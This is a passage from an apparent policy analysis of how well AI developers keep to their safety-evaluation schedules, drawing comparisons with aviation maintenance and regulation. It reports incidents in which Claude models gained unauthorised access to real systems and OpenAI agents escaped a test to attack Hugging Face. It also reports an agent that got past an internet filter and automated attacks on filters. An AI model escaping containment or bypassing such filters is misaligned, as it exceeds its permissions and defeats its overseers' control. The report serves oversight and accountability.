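| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, partly met |
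| Automated attacks on Anthropic's own filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

The log doesn't always show whether a goal was late. Anthropic marked the security projects complete a day after their target date and the policy proposals a week after theirs, but it might have finished either one on time and updated the page later.

Anthropic finished the automated attacks on its biological-weapons filters 87 days before the date set in its roadmap. The goal was to match or outperform everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. The automated system did at least as well as the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic had set the general standard in February, so it couldn't lower the bar once the results were in. But the comparisons used only eight questions, each tried on three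 generations of filter, so they are less independent than 24 separate tests. Anthropic also judged the results itself and had yet to publish a detailed account. Once it met the goal, the company removed it from the roadmap, which no longer sets a date for repeating the exercise on newer filters.

Anthropic's study of extreme security was meant to show how its work would run on isolated networks with strict physical security. On 5 May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed the study by four and a half months to free people for a broader security upgrade. It expected the upgrade to do more for safety and had come to doubt that isolated networks were practical within a year or two. In October it concluded that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, but it had not focused on the physical controls.

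That could well have been the right priority, and Anthropic announced the change and its reasons before the deadline. However, a company that can move its deadlines can meet all of them by postponing the ones it would miss. Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't achieve them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it chose to delay the study or lacked the staff to do both jobs. The same question arose about the backlogs at BP's Carson refinery.

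The third change was to a recurring check in which Anthropic staff examined a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a later repeat on another sample again flagged nothing. If two checks find the same faults, dropping one frees staff for more useful work. Google dropped some software tests for similar reasons.

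A second check is most valuable when the first one fails, which may be rare. If staff examined 1,000 items (an invented number) and found no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about one in 330, at 95% confidence. Anthropic did have trouble with its training data over the same period. The Mythos 5 review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The discontinued check looked for conflicts with the Constitution, so it might not have caught either problem. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it published how many items staff had examined and how many deliberately planted faults they had found.

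In July Anthropic also changed when it must update the public version of the Constitution. The limit is still 90 days, but it now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text instead of from the internal update. If staff revise the text in January and deploy a model trained on it in May, the deadline moves from April to August. Anthropic described this as a clarification. The advantage is that the public text matches the models people are using, but outsiders may wait longer to learn of a revision.

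### Eleven months without filters

The August Risk Report also disclosed a large gap in the coverage of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block exchanges with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

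The stated cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level attacker, according to Clubic's French report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026).

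The filters work continuously, so they are not scheduled checks. The February Risk Report was a scheduled check, but it missed the gap because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

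That is fairly reassuring about the 62 conversations but less so about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. If four of the 378 conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. Reading all 378 would have taken little time compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

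In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It now considers that risk to have been low at the time, according to The Next Web, while Clubic gives the new rating as "low but not negligible". Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have similar undiscovered problems. It separately raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

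In a second failure involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included access to the unreleased Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. An internal check had not found the flaw in the several weeks it was open.

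### Evaluations that reached real computers

Anthropic also discovered that some of its evaluations had gone wrong without anyone noticing. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards for the tests, and that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access.

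The earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents.

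Reading more transcripts might not have helped much. According to the blogger thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. If each of the three incidents was a single test run, someone who read 1,000 of these runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an incident. An automatic check for internet access before each evaluation could have exposed the mistake before the first model started work. Automated evaluation makes such checks more important, since it can produce transcripts much faster than people can read them.

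### Less time at OpenAI and late documents at Google and xAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester told the newspaper that they found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper attributed the shorter times to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

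OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be accurate, because a computer can run many tests overnight but people still need time to work out why a model failed and whether better elicitation would change the result. OpenAI could test its claim by giving a new group of evaluators a week with GPT-4 and the current tools, then comparing their findings with those from the original six months. The Next Web has since reported further OpenAI disclosures about models that escaped from tests, but they don't show how long its evaluations now take.

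On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published the card about three weeks later. In 2023, Google had promised the US government that it would publish reports on significant new models. It told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and had not published a card because the release was experimental. The label affected Google's publication schedule but mattered less to the public, who could use the model within days. A promise to publish when a model is released is weak if the developer can also decide what counts as a release.

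xAI was later still. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to revise it within three months, but the new version didn't appear until 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. The same day it published a model card for Grok 4, which it had launched six weeks earlier. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, had said in July that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but at that point outsiders could not see the results. TechCrunch reported that xAI let the May deadline pass without acknowledging it on its official channels. More recently, according to thezvi, Musk said that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If so, it may be nobody's particular job to notice that a safety document is overdue.

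The late publication of these two documents does not prove that any test was late or inadequate. Google and xAI may have completed every planned evaluation before release, or they may have skipped some. Outsiders could not have known which without the documents.

### The most open company has the longest list

Anthropic has far more recorded lapses than the other developers, but this is poor evidence that it has committed more, because it reported nearly all of them itself, including a three-day delay that nobody outside the company would have noticed. The evidence about OpenAI's testing times came from people who spoke to a newspaper. For Google and xAI, outsiders could check whether publicly promised documents appeared on time, but this would not reveal weak elicitation or missing filters. The Next Web found no rival of Anthropic that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

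Counting known lapses can rank companies in the wrong order. If one developer has ten lapses and discloses eight, while another has 30 and only two become known, the first will look four times as bad despite having a third as many. The blogger thezvi expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as serious as those in the August report, and was surprised that it disclosed so many. But Anthropic also completely redacted one incident that the Mythos 5 review described as among the most informative about the model's alignment.

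Disclosure can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's account of its evaluation incidents drew a critical letter from Congress, while a company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. Requiring every developer to report the same things would reduce this disadvantage and make the records easier to compare.

None of these accounts attributes a lapse to growth. Anthropic blamed a rushed schedule for its weak evaluations, a software setting for the missing filters and other priorities for the delayed study. The Financial Times cited competition, and Google cited the experimental status of its release. Growth may have contributed to some of these lapses, since a company that adds customers and contractors quickly has more systems to keep track of. But Google's card was late even though its parent company's workforce had barely grown.

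Anthropic mentions growth in explaining two changes that were not lapses. In October 2026 it added security goals because it was building more of its own data centres, an attempt to extend its safeguards before a gap opens. In July it had cited "the company's ongoing growth" as one reason to share the fully unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, who still receive a version with minimal redactions. A larger company has more people who could leak sensitive details. But Anthropic relies on the employees who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. If it shared the report with only the required 200, they would be 10% of a company of 2,000 people but 4% of a company of 5,000.

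## How far the findings carry over to AI model evaluation

The public records of AI developers can't show whether growth weakens their evaluations, so anyone who expects it to must argue from older industries. Barkett and colleagues argue this way in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply normalisation of deviance to leading AI developers. They conclude that a developer could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster.

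### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with three disasters. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, as it did before the Challenger launch. False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so the people who could have acted never heard about them. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

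The same mechanisms may operate at AI developers. Developers compete to release models first, and they take good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that the model and the tests are sound. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, and several researchers have resigned, saying their employers put products first. Developers also write, carry out and enforce their own evaluation policies, which resembles Boeing's certification of its own aircraft.

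Barkett and colleagues chose these three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, however, so the argument may be biased by selection on the outcome. Three Mile Island also supports a rival theory, that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. Barkett and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, but one accident can't show which matters more.

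Barkett and colleagues infer drift from the structure of the companies rather than measuring adherence. They don't count how many evaluations were due, late or rushed, and growth is not one of their four mechanisms. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since researchers' resignations and revised safety policies would also fit companies that are learning. They add that AI failures are harder to see than a worn O-ring, and that people in AI are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing staff were. That awareness could reduce drift or just make staff better at describing it.

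One proposed test for telling learning from normalisation is to look at what prompts developers to revise their safety policies. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the policies more permissive. The policies are public, so a researcher could run this test now. However, it leaves out staff shortages. Anthropic had just missed a deadline when it doubled its interval between evaluations, and it blamed a rushed schedule. Neither is a new safety finding or a competitive event. To test the effect of growth, the researcher would also need to know when each developer's evaluation workload rose.

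### What differs about testing a model

Many aircraft parts wear at rates that mechanics can measure, so an airline can defend an inspection interval with data from its fleet. A released model doesn't wear, so if nobody changes it, the same test should give roughly the same result a year later. But evaluators' knowledge of the model goes out of date as its surroundings change. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons to update an assessment, including further training, new tools, more computing power when the model answers, new uses and better evaluation methods. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

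Developers could still use data to set the interval between evaluations. They could retest an old model every month with the latest tools and record how much its score rises. If the score started 12 points below a danger threshold and rose by three points a month, it would reach the threshold in four months, so the interval should be shorter than that.

Another difference is that an airline that adds aircraft also adds scheduled checks, while an AI developer that doubles its users can serve them all with a model it has already tested. The developer will have more usage to monitor for signs of harm, but the number of evaluations due depends on how many models it releases, how often it changes them and how many risks it tests for. Revenue is therefore an even worse guide to workload at an AI developer than at an airline.

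Many model evaluations are event-based. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European code requires a full risk process whenever a developer makes a major deployment decision. Faster releases therefore increase the number of evaluations due and leave less time for each. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. At 20 days each, a specialist team that works 250 days a year could do 12 evaluations, one after another. If two models were due for release in the same month, the team would have ten days for each unless managers delayed a release or found more staff.

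A developer can do less assessment work by showing that a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that releases three models together and concentrates its assessment on the most capable one. This saves time, but it could leave a risk unassessed if a smaller model had an unusual ability that quick tests missed.

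Automation can add capacity quickly, as it does in software testing. Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters suggest that computers can take over some skilled work as well as routine tests. But elicitation still depends on human judgement, and the code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years' relevant work. In the capacity model described earlier, with 20% slack, three years' training and work growing by 50% a year, staff could do only about 36% of the evaluations due. Hiring experienced evaluators from elsewhere can prevent this shortfall at one developer but not across the whole industry.

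The table contains judgements about whether each mechanism could work the same way at an AI developer, but no data on how often any of them does.

| Mechanism | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wear between checks | Not at all | An unchanged model doesn't wear, though test results go out of date |
| Capacity lag | Partly | New models and changes add evaluations, but new customers don't, and computers can do some of the work |
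| Capability trap | Partly | Neglected tests go out of date, but skipping an evaluation doesn't cause breakdowns that take up evaluators' time |
| Production pressure and shorter checks | Fully | A fixed release date leaves less time to test, and a rushed test tends to make a model look safer |
| Dilution of experience | Partly | New evaluators may not notice weak elicitation, but nobody has long experience of the newest models |
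| Normalisation of deviance | Partly | Uneventful releases reassure staff, but the limits are often less precise than an engineering specification |
| Structural secrecy | Fully | Larger companies have more teams and rely more on summaries, whatever they make |
| Coverage gaps | Fully | Staff can open new platforms without extending the safeguards, as Anthropic did with its contractors |
| Weak or overstretched oversight | Partly | Regulators may fall behind, but they have far fewer companies to watch and have only just begun |

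### Deadlines that developers don't set themselves

Europe, California and New York have introduced deadlines that a developer can't simply rewrite. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the European code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's deadlines are in AGORA's copy of the state's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

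| Rules | Regular deadlines | For a new model | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions; review of the safety framework every 12 months | Full assessment before release | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Public report by the time of release | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries |
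| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule; registration details renewed every two years | Public report by the time of release | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

How easily a developer can make its three-monthly summaries less frequent depends on who controls the interval. In California, a developer can choose a six-month schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. In New York, the developer must persuade the regulator first, which is closer to how the FAA treats many changes to maintenance schedules.

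The European six-month deadline doesn't apply if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, an exception that may matter for a fast-growing developer. If the developer expected a release in three weeks and it slipped by three months, the old model could go much longer than six months without an updated report. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith and receives an interim version, the code also lets the developer send its report up to 15 working days late, about as long as the public waited for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

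Incidents have their own reporting deadlines. European signatories have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But both states define a critical incident so narrowly that a late or careless evaluation would not count. Their definitions mostly cover death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

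Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and fine developers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls among the Office's powers. Europe therefore now has a regulator that can stop a model's use, much as the FAA can ground an airline. But the code doesn't require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model.

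New York's law forbids large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, so the state may have to rely heavily on what developers report.

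These regulators could also develop a capacity lag. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter expected it to cover about five to 15 developers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the AI Act's computing-power threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 people. New York will charge large developers the full cost of administering its law. That should let its budget grow with the work, which the FAA's doesn't do automatically, but new staff will still need training.

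No compliance record yet shows how punctual developers are. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. This figure is the closest available to a count of missed obligations, but it concerns copyright and transparency rather than safety checks, and Mondaq gives no total to compare it with.

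Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still included the Commission's questioning of the two companies among its main items.

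California's first yearly report is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will give anonymised totals for critical incidents. Summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders won't learn whether the summaries were submitted on time unless a regulator discloses it.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run stayed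 on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's post explaining its own three incidents says that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a trained model) for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

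The FAA imposed its limits on ValuJet and Boeing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause. A company can act faster than a regulator and knows its own systems better. But both companies had a commercial reason to restart, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its condition for restarting. The causes also differed. The FAA restricted ValuJet because the airline had outgrown its ability to oversee its work, but security incidents triggered the AI pauses.

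The pauses also did little to match evaluation capacity to the number of releases. They lasted two weeks, or ten working days, which is half the time the European code suggests for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some evaluations, so evaluators could have had a backlog when work resumed. Halting them may have been unavoidable, because the tests themselves had put outsiders at risk, which aircraft inspections rarely do. A closer equivalent of the FAA's limits would prevent a developer from releasing another model until outside evaluators had repeated a sample of tests on the last one.

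### Figures that developers could publish

Developers could publish five sets of figures every quarter:

- The number of evaluations due, done on time, done late and missed, for every model, including those that only staff use.
- The working days that evaluators had with the final version of each model before the release decision, and the total staff time they spent.
- The share of evaluations that a second team repeated, and how much higher the model scored the second time.
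- Every change to an interval or deadline, with the reason and whether the developer had already missed the old one.
- The number of evaluators, the share with less than a year's experience, and the number of models released or substantially changed.

The European code already requires part of the first item. Its yearly framework review must list every departure from the framework, with reasons, but the code doesn't require developers to publish the list or state how many checks were due. The staff time and repeat tests would help reveal evaluations that had been cut back, and the last item would allow a comparison with growth.

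A researcher could test for capacity lag the same way as at an airline, by checking whether evaluations that need rare specialists fall behind schedule more than automated ones when releases speed up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in punctuality from 95% to 85%, the researcher would need about 275 evaluations, split evenly between periods of slow and fast growth. If ten developers each released four models a year and tested each model for the European code's four main risks, they would produce 160 evaluations a year, so collecting 275 would take nearly two years. It would probably take longer, because evaluations at the same developer tend to resemble one another.

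Developers could improve their adherence figures by listing fewer checks, much as some FAA inspectors avoided recording risks that would give them more work. A regulator could prevent this by deciding which evaluations are due. Developers will need to keep some test questions secret, particularly those about biological weapons, but publishing the dates, staff numbers and hours for each evaluation would not help anyone build such weapons.
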